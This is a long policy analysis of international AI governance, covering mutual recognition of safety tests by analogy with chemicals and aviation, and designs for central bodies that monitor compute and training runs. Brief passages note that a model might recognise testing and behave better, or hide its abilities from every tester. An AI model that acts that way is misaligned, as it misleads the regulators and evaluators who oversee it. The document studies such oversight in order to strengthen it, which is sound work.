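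States can recognise different things, and the choice determines how much judgement they give up.

| What a state accepts | Existing example | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Safety studies of chemicals | Whether the product is safe enough, and on what conditions |
| The tester's competence | Accreditation of laboratories | Which tests to require, and what to do about the results |
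| The final approval | Adoption certificates under the Hague convention; some aircraft parts and repairs | Little, apart from exceptions and emergency measures |

For example, a state could accept British data on how well a model carries out cyberattacks and still ban the model from its power grid. If it had agreed to accept British approval of the model, it would have much less freedom to impose that ban.

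### Safety data for chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries must show each government how the product affects fish, rats and soil. If every government required its own version of each test, the company would have to pay to repeat similar studies, and many more animals would die. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, addressed this in 1981 with a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD says its decisions legally bind every member that does not abstain when its council adopts them.

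The system starts with Test Guidelines, in which national experts agree on how to run particular tests. The laboratory must also follow the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover how it plans, records and reports a study. The United States introduced rules of this kind in the late 1970s, after officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which ran a large share of the country's toxicity tests, had invented some of its results.

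A government monitoring authority then inspects the laboratory and audits its studies. The monitoring programme must itself pass an on-site evaluation by a team from other countries, as the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes. Once the study, the laboratory and the national programme have all met these conditions, the OECD requires its members and the non-members that have joined the system to accept the data.

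The monitoring requirement came eight years after the duty to accept data. Guidance from the Government of Canada explains that a 1989 act limited the duty to data from countries that had set up a monitoring authority. An AI agreement could include this safeguard from the start.

States must accept the data when they assess a chemical, but they draw their own conclusions. The EU decided in 2004 to withdraw the weedkiller atrazine, while American farmers still use it. This freedom probably makes the system easier to join, because a government can accept a foreign study without accepting the foreign government's attitude to risk.

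Countries outside the OECD join in two stages. According to the OECD, a provisional member must already accept data from the others while it builds its monitoring programme. It becomes a full member only once the programme passes its evaluation. By 2020, seven non-OECD countries were full members, including India, Brazil and South Africa. China, the world's largest chemical producer, was not among them, so a recognition system can evidently be useful without every major producer.

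The OECD credits the system with saving governments and industry about €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* shows that this figure, from a 2019 report, covers the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme, including shared assessments and common document formats. The estimate also relies on surveys, which suggested that without the programme a country would reject 30% of another's test data on industrial chemicals and 35% of its data on new pesticides and biocides. The figure is therefore uncertain, but the programme costs under €9 million a year to run, so even far smaller savings would justify it.

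Agreeing on test methods is slow. The OECD's *Draft Decision of the Council Supplementing the Decision of the Council* (2006) describes how one was developed for measuring the effect of chemicals on duckweed, a small water plant. Experts identified the need for the test at a workshop in 1995. They held meetings and organised a ring test, in which several laboratories run the same procedure and compare results. They discussed details including the length of the test, the size of the vessel and the brightness of the light. The guideline reached the OECD's council for adoption in March 2006, eleven years after the workshop.

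### Aircraft approvals

The aviation agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, goes further than the chemicals system because it covers approvals as well as data. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 7 March 2011 concerning the conclusion of the Agreement* (2011) defines an airworthiness approval as including a finding that an aircraft's design meets the applicable standards.

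Suppose Boeing designs a new airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the authority of the country where the design originates, decides which safety requirements apply, examines the evidence and certifies the aircraft. Boeing also needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before European airlines can fly the airliner. As the "validating authority", EASA starts from the FAA's findings and decides what else it needs to check.

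How much EASA checks depends on the risk. EASA explains that, for some products, an American approval is valid in Europe without further technical review. In other cases, EASA issues its own certificate based on the FAA's work, or examines selected parts of the design, such as new technology. Repairs and minor changes generally need the least review, and new types of aircraft need the most. According to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*, the detailed procedures also cover support for products after import, which matters because many faults appear only in service.

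A Bilateral Oversight Board, co-chaired by the FAA and the European Commission, meets regularly to evaluate how the agreement is working. The authorities must share information that affects a design during validation, and an annex published by the FAA lets them certify a product jointly. Either side can still take immediate action against a safety risk.

Regulators have tended to rely more on each other's approvals over time. In September 2017, the FAA and EASA signed a revision to their agreement that let each accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). The first of two crashes of nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft happened thirteen months later.

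### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, before that revision, so the revision did not cause the failure. The aircraft updated a design that the FAA first certified in 1967 and added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Wings Magazine explains that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and kept pushing the nose down if that sensor malfunctioned. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

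The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Other authorities had relied on the FAA's certification, so the failure affected their approvals too.

Aviation authorities that had relied on the FAA stopped trusting its judgement within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March.

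Restoring trust took much longer. EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return:

- investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently
- EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself and make them mandatory
- EASA had to complete an independent review that went beyond those changes
- pilots had to receive adequate training

City A.M.'s *Boeing 737 Max* reported that EASA would not accept the FAA's verdict on the aircraft and insisted on its own tests. The review occupied about 20 experts for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). That would be about 33 person-years if they worked on it full-time. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said his staff had run their own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others" (Business Traveler USA, *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe's Skies*).

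The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. When EASA cleared it in January 2021, Brazil and Canada had already done so but China had not, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Some EU states still had their own bans in place. China's regulator issued its conditions in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Trade tensions with the United States may have prolonged the delay, and outsiders could not easily separate them from the engineering concerns.

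AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service* reported that EASA eventually required the same modifications as the FAA. EASA also added a few operating conditions, such as a temporary limit on using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. EASA was working with Boeing and the FAA throughout, and its questions may have influenced what the FAA required, so the similar requirements do not necessarily mean that the second review was unnecessary. European passengers also had good reason to want a second opinion, because the FAA had made the original mistake.

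EASA could carry out the review because it certifies Airbus aircraft and so employs engineers who can examine an airliner's design. A regulator that had cut its technical staff and relied on foreign approvals would have had to keep the MAX grounded or trust a foreign regulator again. This problem is serious for AI because few states have such staff, and recognition gives the others a reason never to hire them. EASA also had Boeing's cooperation, partly because Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in Europe. The White House's request in September 2026 that developers withhold models from Britain suggests that an AI tester could lose access just when it wanted to check the host state's work.

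The aviation agreement survived, and its amended procedures took effect in June 2025. An authority can routinely rely on another and still conduct a full independent review after a failure, as long as someone pays to keep reviewers on staff.

### An illustration with ten states and twelve models

Mutual recognition reduces duplicate evaluations. Suppose that ten states each want an evaluation of the same twelve models. If each state runs its own, they need 120 evaluations. With full recognition they need only 12, one for each model, which is 90% fewer.

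Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and any one test has a 0.1 probability of missing it. If two teams test the model independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If national bodies instead recognize a single test of each model, they save the second team's work, but the probability of a miss is ten times as high.

This comparison assumes that the teams share their results. A state that runs its own test and sees nobody else's still has a 0.1 probability of missing the danger, the same as if it had accepted another state's result. If ten states tested in secret, it is very unlikely that all of them would miss the danger, but one state's discovery would not protect the states that missed it.

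The figure of 0.01 is also correct only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, which is unlikely if both teams use the same method. Suppose 0.08 of each team's 0.1 chance of missing the danger comes from a flaw in the shared method, such as a question set that omits the relevant kind of attack, and the rest comes from the team's own mistakes. A second test can then catch only what the first team missed through its own mistakes. The probability that both teams miss the danger is just over 0.08, and adding more teams that use the same method cannot reduce it below 0.08.

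Shared tools have caused this kind of problem in chemical testing. One OECD guideline for measuring how poisonous a substance is when swallowed came with statistical software from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In January 2003 the OECD secretariat noticed errors in the software's decision logic. Laboratories using it could all have made the same mistake, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that their results were right.

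AI evaluators share tools too. Many run their tests in Inspect, software that the British institute published in 2024, and they often use the same public benchmarks or grade answers with the same AI model. They can also make the same mistake without sharing tools. If a model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves better when it does, ten laboratories could all wrongly pass it.

Shared methods make foreign results easier to accept, but they also make it more likely that a mistake goes unnoticed everywhere. A reasonable compromise would be to have two teams evaluate each model with deliberately different methods and let the other eight states rely on both sets of results. That would take 24 evaluations, which still saves 80% of the work. The probability of a miss would be close to 0.01 only if the methods really differed. No method helps much against a model that hides its abilities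 from every tester.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged a safe model 5% of the time, ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. States would need a way to settle conflicting results, or the strictest result would tend to prevail whether or not it was right.

### What exists for frontier AI

No agreement yet requires one state to accept another's safety tests of a frontier model. The nearest proposal is in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which came from a group convened at Oxford when Britain was expected to pass a law on frontier AI. The paper recommends an international system in which evaluators and regulators give one another "mutual safety assurances".

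Under the plan, British law would cover a foreign company if its systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Britain would rely on credible assurances from the company's home regulator where it could, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. For instance, if an American authority had tested a model to a suitable standard, Britain would not repeat the work. If the model then began to damage British computer networks, the British government could act without waiting for the US government.

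Like the aviation agreement, the plan combines everyday reliance with a reserve power. But a British statute can decide only what Britain accepts, so on its own it would create one-sided equivalence. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that no state can build the wider system alone. They also don't settle what makes a foreign assurance credible, which is the hardest question. For instance, without published reports from the American AI centre, it would be hard to show that its assurance met any demanding test.

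*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, recounts the new government's promise in 2024 to regulate frontier development, but Britain has not passed the law.

Accreditation is further developed, but it covers only the tester's competence. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) links the national bodies that accredit laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) links those that accredit certifiers. A laboratory asks its national accreditation body to check its staff, equipment and methods against an international standard, and assessors from other countries examine the accreditation body. Bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own, so a Japanese customer can rely on a British laboratory's report without visiting the laboratory.

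Regulators need not accept accredited results unless their own law requires it. Accreditors also have little to check a frontier laboratory against, because there is no agreed method for testing, for example, whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Companies can already obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

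Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a limited form of recognition. It lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in a foreign country to do the work of European "notified bodies", the organisations that certify certain high-risk AI products. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the foreign body must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent level of compliance. It would then assess products against European rules, so the EU would recognise the assessor but not the other country's law.

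Article 39 also does not cover general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises. Even for high-risk systems, many providers may assess their own products without a notified body. The Office could read a British report on a frontier model, and the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but neither obliges the Commission to accept another state's conclusion.

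An agreement under Article 39 would also be vulnerable to wider political disputes. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for new medical devices, although Swiss testing had not become any worse. The EU had declined to update its agreement with Switzerland while the two sides were deadlocked over a broader treaty.

American states are creating audits and reports that other jurisdictions might one day recognise. Illinois plans annual audits, and California requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. California's law also allows the state's emergency office to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. This provision does not cover foreign rules.

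CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that the states' definitions and scope also differ from one another and from those abroad. An audit for Illinois will address Illinois's requirements, so a foreign regulator would have to check whether those match its own before relying on the results.

### How the 2026 index measures recognition

In the World Internet Conference's index, at most seven of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition. Under the index's scoring rules, this low result is not a count of countries that recognise one another's AI certificates.

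Researchers answered six yes-or-no questions for each country. Only one concerns recognition itself, namely whether the national accreditation body has signed an ILAC or IAF arrangement. The others cover agreements with foreign regulators, cross-border complaints, joint investigations, decisions against foreign AI providers, and reviews of AI services from abroad.

To count as having relatively stable arrangements, a country must have taken part in joint investigations or similar cooperation and must have made decisions about foreign providers. It must also either accept cross-border complaints or review foreign services. Only the top tier requires it to recognise others' certificates. A country that had signed every accreditation arrangement and several cooperation agreements, but had done nothing else on the list, would fall into the lowest of the five tiers.

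The result is therefore better evidence about enforcement across borders than about recognition. Even the accreditation question shows little about frontier AI, because a country's accreditation body could have signed an ILAC arrangement to cover laboratories that test water or concrete. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement between two security agencies.

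The Conference's advice is more useful here than its score. It recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only "gradually" exploring recognition of results. It also says a verification record should include the scope of testing, the risks found, the measures taken against them, the remaining risks and a review date. A foreign regulator would need most of these to decide whether a result covered what it needed to know.

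### Reproducibility, updates and lenient states

Recognising another body's test means assuming that a second laboratory would have found roughly the same thing. The institutes' joint tests showed that this is often doubtful for frontier AI. An AI system is also harder to specify than a chemical, because its behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards as well as the underlying model.

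Supporters of recognition can reply that chemical tests were not naturally reproducible either, and that ring tests and detailed guidelines made them so. AI institutes could do the same, beginning with the tests they understand best. The difficulty is doing this quickly enough. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the main international standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can begin sooner. It suggests that a smaller group of like-minded countries would respond faster but have less legitimacy. Even in a smaller group, a method can go out of date while experts are still discussing it.

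In the meantime, it makes sense for states to accept evidence of danger more readily than evidence of safety. If a competent laboratory gets a model to break into a test network, the model can do it, and other states can check the record without repeating the whole evaluation. If the laboratory fails, the model may be incapable, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Developers would dislike this approach because they most want other states to accept evidence of safety.

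A correct result can also become outdated. If a developer retrains a model, connects it to new tools or relaxes its safeguards, the original result describes a system no longer in use. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone discovers a new way around its safeguards. The obvious remedy is to recognise a result only for a specified version and configuration, with an expiry date and a new test after any major update, as the World Internet Conference also recommends.

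Someone then has to decide which updates are major, and the developer knows the most about the changes but also gains the most from calling them minor. The 737 MAX is a warning here too, because it was an update and its regulator did not fully understand the most dangerous change. A safer rule would require developers to report all changes above a low threshold and let the testers decide which ones need a new evaluation, though this would cost more and delay some harmless updates.

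The remaining assumption is that no state will lower its standards to attract developers. Mutual recognition strengthens the incentive to do so. A state with weak tests can normally offer a company easy access only to its own market, but if nine other states must accept its approval, it can offer easy access to all ten markets.

Medical device manufacturers could choose among certifiers in different EU countries, and a certificate from any of them let the manufacturer sell throughout the EU. In 2012 undercover journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* found a certifier willing to approve an invented hip implant with dangerous flaws. The EU responded to this and other scandals by sending joint teams from the Commission and other member states to inspect certifiers. An AI agreement could include similar inspections and let members stop accepting results from a state that fails them.

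States could also remove the choice by fixing which authority tests each developer. In aviation, for example, Boeing cannot choose EASA over the FAA as its main certifier. Frontier developers would find it hard to move anyway, given their need for computing power. But a fixed rule would leave each developer's testing to its home government, which may be reluctant to hold back a national champion. Inspecting the laboratories would not remove that reluctance, so other states would still want a second team, outside the host state, to test the most dangerous models.

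## Designs for a central international body

Under mutual recognition, the developer's home government would conduct the first test of most models. A central international body could provide an outside check, but proposals for one differ widely in what it would do.

A central international body could have five functions: scientific assessment, standard setting, certification, inspection and enforcement. Scientific assessment means reviewing the evidence so that governments argue from the same facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel for AI. Standards could include common test methods. Certification is a formal finding that a state or company meets a standard, and inspection means checking on site instead of relying on what the state or company reports. Central bodies rarely carry out enforcement themselves.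 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models. Four roughly match the functions above: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, and enforcing standards or restrictions. The other three are emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. The proposals range widely, from a panel to assess AI research, which France and Canada envisaged in 2018, to a UN-backed control agency that Turchin and colleagues considered "functionally equivalent to a world government".

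Many proposals are modelled on organisations founded decades ago. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who rely on such analogies may underestimate how much the world has changed, since states now tend to extend existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. This is a reason to examine where each borrowed model fits AI worst.

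### Certifying states, after aviation and money laundering

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave national regulators to oversee companies. It would cover only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence work.

Designs for a central AI body borrow from three existing organizations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The International Maritime Organization works similarly, and ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that fails its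 audit. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and examines whether each state's laws work in practice, measuring them against 11 intended outcomes. It puts weak performers on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business in those states.

The AI version would work in four steps:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators and industry.
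2. Each state writes the standards into its own law.
3. The organisation examines whether the state has the right laws and can enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified state. They can also refuse to sell that state advanced chips.

The paper sketches a licensing law that would meet such standards. It would apply to any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. Before starting, the developer would tell its national regulator about the data, training procedure and hardware, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. Companies that train large models would also need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. These data centres could not rent computing power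 to an unlicensed developer.

The central body would not normally see the model. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because leading states would fear that international inspectors might pass technical secrets to rivals, as some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves. ICAO offers similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

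Trade restrictions on uncertified countries cost the states that impose them, so each state would rather leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. This arrangement would be harder to launch than a looser agreement, and the departure of a few large markets could lead other states to leave too.

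Aviation is an encouraging precedent partly because no government gains when another country's airliner crashes. But a government may well believe that it gains from developing AI faster and with fewer checks than its rivals. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, but reply that these states also share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and in keeping dangerous tools from smaller actors. They would reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear states, and perhaps start with a small group of countries. That seems enough for agreement on a few extreme risks, though it is less clear that it would support a licensing system for every large model.

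A more practical problem with the import ban is that a car designed with the help of an uncertified chatbot looks like any other car, whereas an aircraft has its nationality marked on the fuselage. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. A ban on AI services sold directly across borders would be easier to apply than one that covered AI used anywhere in a supply chain.

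The penalty would also affect states very unequally. FATF has about 40 members, and its lists work because most other countries need access to those members' banks. If the United States refused certification, other states would have to give up American AI services to enforce the penalty, and would probably risk their supply of chips. A small country could not resist this system for long, but one of the two main host states might.

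### Inspecting data centres, after the nuclear agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that could eventually inspect data centres itself. Like the IAEA, it would have a mandate both to spread the technology's benefits and to guard against its dangers.

National regulators would come first. They would require developers to give notice of very large training runs, and might later require a risk assessment or prior approval. They would also audit data centres and decide whether a risky model could go on sale. The usual threshold when Belfield wrote was 10²⁶ FLOP, and he expected governments to raise it to keep covering only a handful of models. The international agency would turn the national rules into common safeguards and check that states applied them, starting with published documents and remote monitoring.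 Inspections would come last. The IAEA dates from 1957, but its members did not settle the model agreement for its inspections until the early 1970s.

Belfield proposes backing the agency with a separate Secure Chips Agreement. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars states from exporting nuclear material to countries outside the IAEA's safeguards. States that make advanced AI chips would refuse to sell them in large quantities to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by complying. It could not easily stockpile chips in advance, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

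To enforce the agreement, governments would need to know where the chips are. Belfield suggests giving each chip a unique identity and recording every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Timing a chip's reply to a cryptographic challenge could also help verify its location, because a chip smuggled to another continent would take measurably longer to respond. The controls would affect very few chips, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

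The nuclear model is weakest as a guide for AI where it relies on counting material. IAEA inspectors can compare a plant's records with the material in its stores, so removing eight kilograms of plutonium, which they treat as enough for a possible bomb, would create a discrepancy between the two. However, a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

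Belfield answers that producing a model takes physical resources, even if the finished model may be intangible. A leading training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, the output of one of the world's largest nuclear plants. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

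Inspecting training works well for models that nobody has trained yet. It does little about copies of existing models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An inspector could confirm that a developer trained a model legally without knowing who else had a copy. Belfield therefore wants stronger security requirements for developers. He reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Companies below that level probably could not stop an organised criminal group from stealing their models. Security requirements also cannot prevent copying when developers publish a model's weights, as several do.

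The NPT also exempts the states that an AI agency would most need to inspect. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and the IAEA verifies the declarations of the other parties. Most of the important data centres for frontier AI are in those two countries. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than a universal one. Such an agency would be much easier to set up, but it could not assure its members about what China was training. He pointed out that American export controls already cut China off from the best chips, so an agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access.

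Belfield defends the IAEA against critics who say it has failed, arguing that most assessments find it remarkably successful and that nearly every country has joined. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, even though the IAEA had found the country in breach of its obligations in 1993, ten years before it left the NPT. The inspectors had done their job, but the Security Council's members did not act forcefully enough to stop North Korea. An AI agency that depended on the Council would do even worse against the United States or China, since either could veto action against itself.

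### Halting superintelligence, after arms control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. It wants governments to stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty published for MIRI, and MIRI's *Summary* sets out the treaty's fifteen articles.

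The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training that adapts an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring. People could keep using today's AI systems, and the treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for some specialised models, such as medical ones.

A company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would first give its code, data and estimated computation to the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The technical body would monitor the training and could pause it. A domestic agency in each country would enforce the rules, including a ban on research that could lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide.

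An Executive Council would govern the system by unanimous decision. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so each could veto anything the technical body did. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The draft takes most of its mechanisms from arms-control treaties. Its data exchanges and inspections come from START I, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, and some of its factory monitoring comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Its short-notice "challenge inspections" come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft applies these mechanisms to clusters of chips instead of weapons. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into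 a monitored facility.

A country that refused to join and tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, the treaty would recognise a right to make limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The attacking state would have to explain itself publicly and end its attacks once the work stopped, and the Council would review whether they had been necessary and proportionate. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

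Scher and colleagues propose global enforcement because they expect others to catch up during a narrower pause. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would in perhaps a couple of years if the two countries paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere. Global enforcement follows fairly naturally if superintelligence carries something like a 10% chance of human extinction, but a reader who thinks the danger remote will see a treaty that gives up valuable technology and permits air strikes to prevent something that is very unlikely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge downsides that include lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the end of the American lead.

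The veto is the design's weak point, even if one accepts the design's premises. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, the Council could not confirm the violation without China's vote. MIRI answers that each country would also monitor the other with its own intelligence services and could act on credible evidence. Arms control has long worked this way, and it has sometimes failed. For example, the United States left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and the treaty ended.

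Chips are also easier to hide than missiles, since 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers. To find the chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. These methods might miss some small clusters, but anyone building superintelligence would presumably need many such clusters. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist. MIRI suggests smaller steps first, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of major training runs.

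### A narrow binding core, after bank regulation

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a July paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most international efforts try to govern too much of AI at once. He proposes that states make binding rules only for two extreme risks that cross borders: people losing control of the most advanced systems, and someone using them for a biological, cyber or military attack. States would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident formats, and each would decide everything else for itself, from content rules to industrial policy.

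His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Two international bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board, identified the banks whose collapse could endanger the whole system. They consider a bank's size, its complexity, its ties to other banks and how easily others could replace it. The list has usually contained about 30 banks. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses, plan for their own failure and undergo closer supervision. States regulate other banks largely as they choose.

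Stauffacher's core would similarly apply to systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and are judged to have abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals, and states would negotiate the rules in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In describing the core, he does not say which national body would apply the rules or what would happen to a state that refused them.

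It relies on an inducement instead. Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject any binding regime that seems designed to protect the leaders' advantage, so they must get access to the technology in return. That could mean help with adapting open models to local languages, or regional computing centres. The NPT contains a comparable promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and he notes that many developing countries feel its richer members never properly kept it. He wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early".

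The banking precedent is less binding than the core Stauffacher builds on it, because the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force and each member has to put them into its own law. The committee is also small, with members from 28 jurisdictions, and its supervisors meet regularly and deal with the same large banks. Foreign banks that want to operate in New York or London have good reason to satisfy them. Stauffacher would move the negotiation for AI to the United Nations, where 118 countries that belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives would have a voice. This would address the complaint about legitimacy, but would lose the speed and familiarity that made the banking rules possible. He replies that a very narrow core leaves less to disagree about, and that rules based on what a system can do apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers.

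Governments do not always follow their plans for failing banks in a crisis, even though regulators can read a bank's size from audited accounts and have centuries of bank failures to learn from. Credit Suisse was on the list of important banks when it nearly collapsed in March 2023, but the Swiss government used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS instead of following the prepared plan. A host state would face the same temptation to improvise in an AI emergency.

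### Letting the institutes call a pause

A fifth design builds on existing bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give a network of national AI security institutes the authority to halt development of a dangerous model.

The institutes would set a threshold of training computation, for which the paper gives no figure. Institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during and after training, with access to at least some of their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and its attitude to safety. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the treaty's member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and according to the paper, it needs both the United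 States and China.

This design borrows from the auditing of high-risk industries, particularly nuclear power. American nuclear regulators, for instance, set a goal for new reactors of less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage each year. A developer might similarly have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its model's risks stay below a set level.

Nuclear engineers can estimate such a probability because they know how pumps and valves fail. AI testers have no comparable knowledge, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's view that before governments intervene, they need tests that convincingly show a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the earlier treaty proposals, argue that developers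 should have to show that their models are safe, as in other risky industries.

The treaty is closer to the second view, since it requires the institutes to be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable. With present methods, an honest institute might never be convinced, and a conditional pause could become a general one. The proposal expresses hope that research on evaluations will help and that safety cases can draw on several kinds of evidence in the meantime.

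The proposal also leaves open how the institutes would settle disagreements. Disagreements are likely, because some tests require a security clearance and the institute in the developer's own country may be the only one able to run them. The others would have to accept its findings, so they would again be relying on the developer's home government. The institutes' existing network does not include China. The treaty includes no penalty for a state that refuses to join, though Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives.

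### How well a compute threshold holds

All five designs use training computation, or compute, to decide which models need attention. Officials can estimate compute before training starts, but they often can't tell what a model can do until it has been trained. Training also requires chips and power stations, which are easier to find than ideas. Scholefield and colleagues describe the compute threshold as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination without classifying them as dangerous.

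Proposals differ widely on the compute threshold. Miotti and Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, the figure also used in the EU's AI Act. The top of Stauffacher's range is a million times higher than Miotti and Wasil's figure. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in purpose, since a ban intended to leave a wide safety margin needs a far lower threshold than a rule aimed at the few largest models.

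An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that.

- A data centre with 1,000 H100s, the size at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days.
- A cluster of 16, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴.

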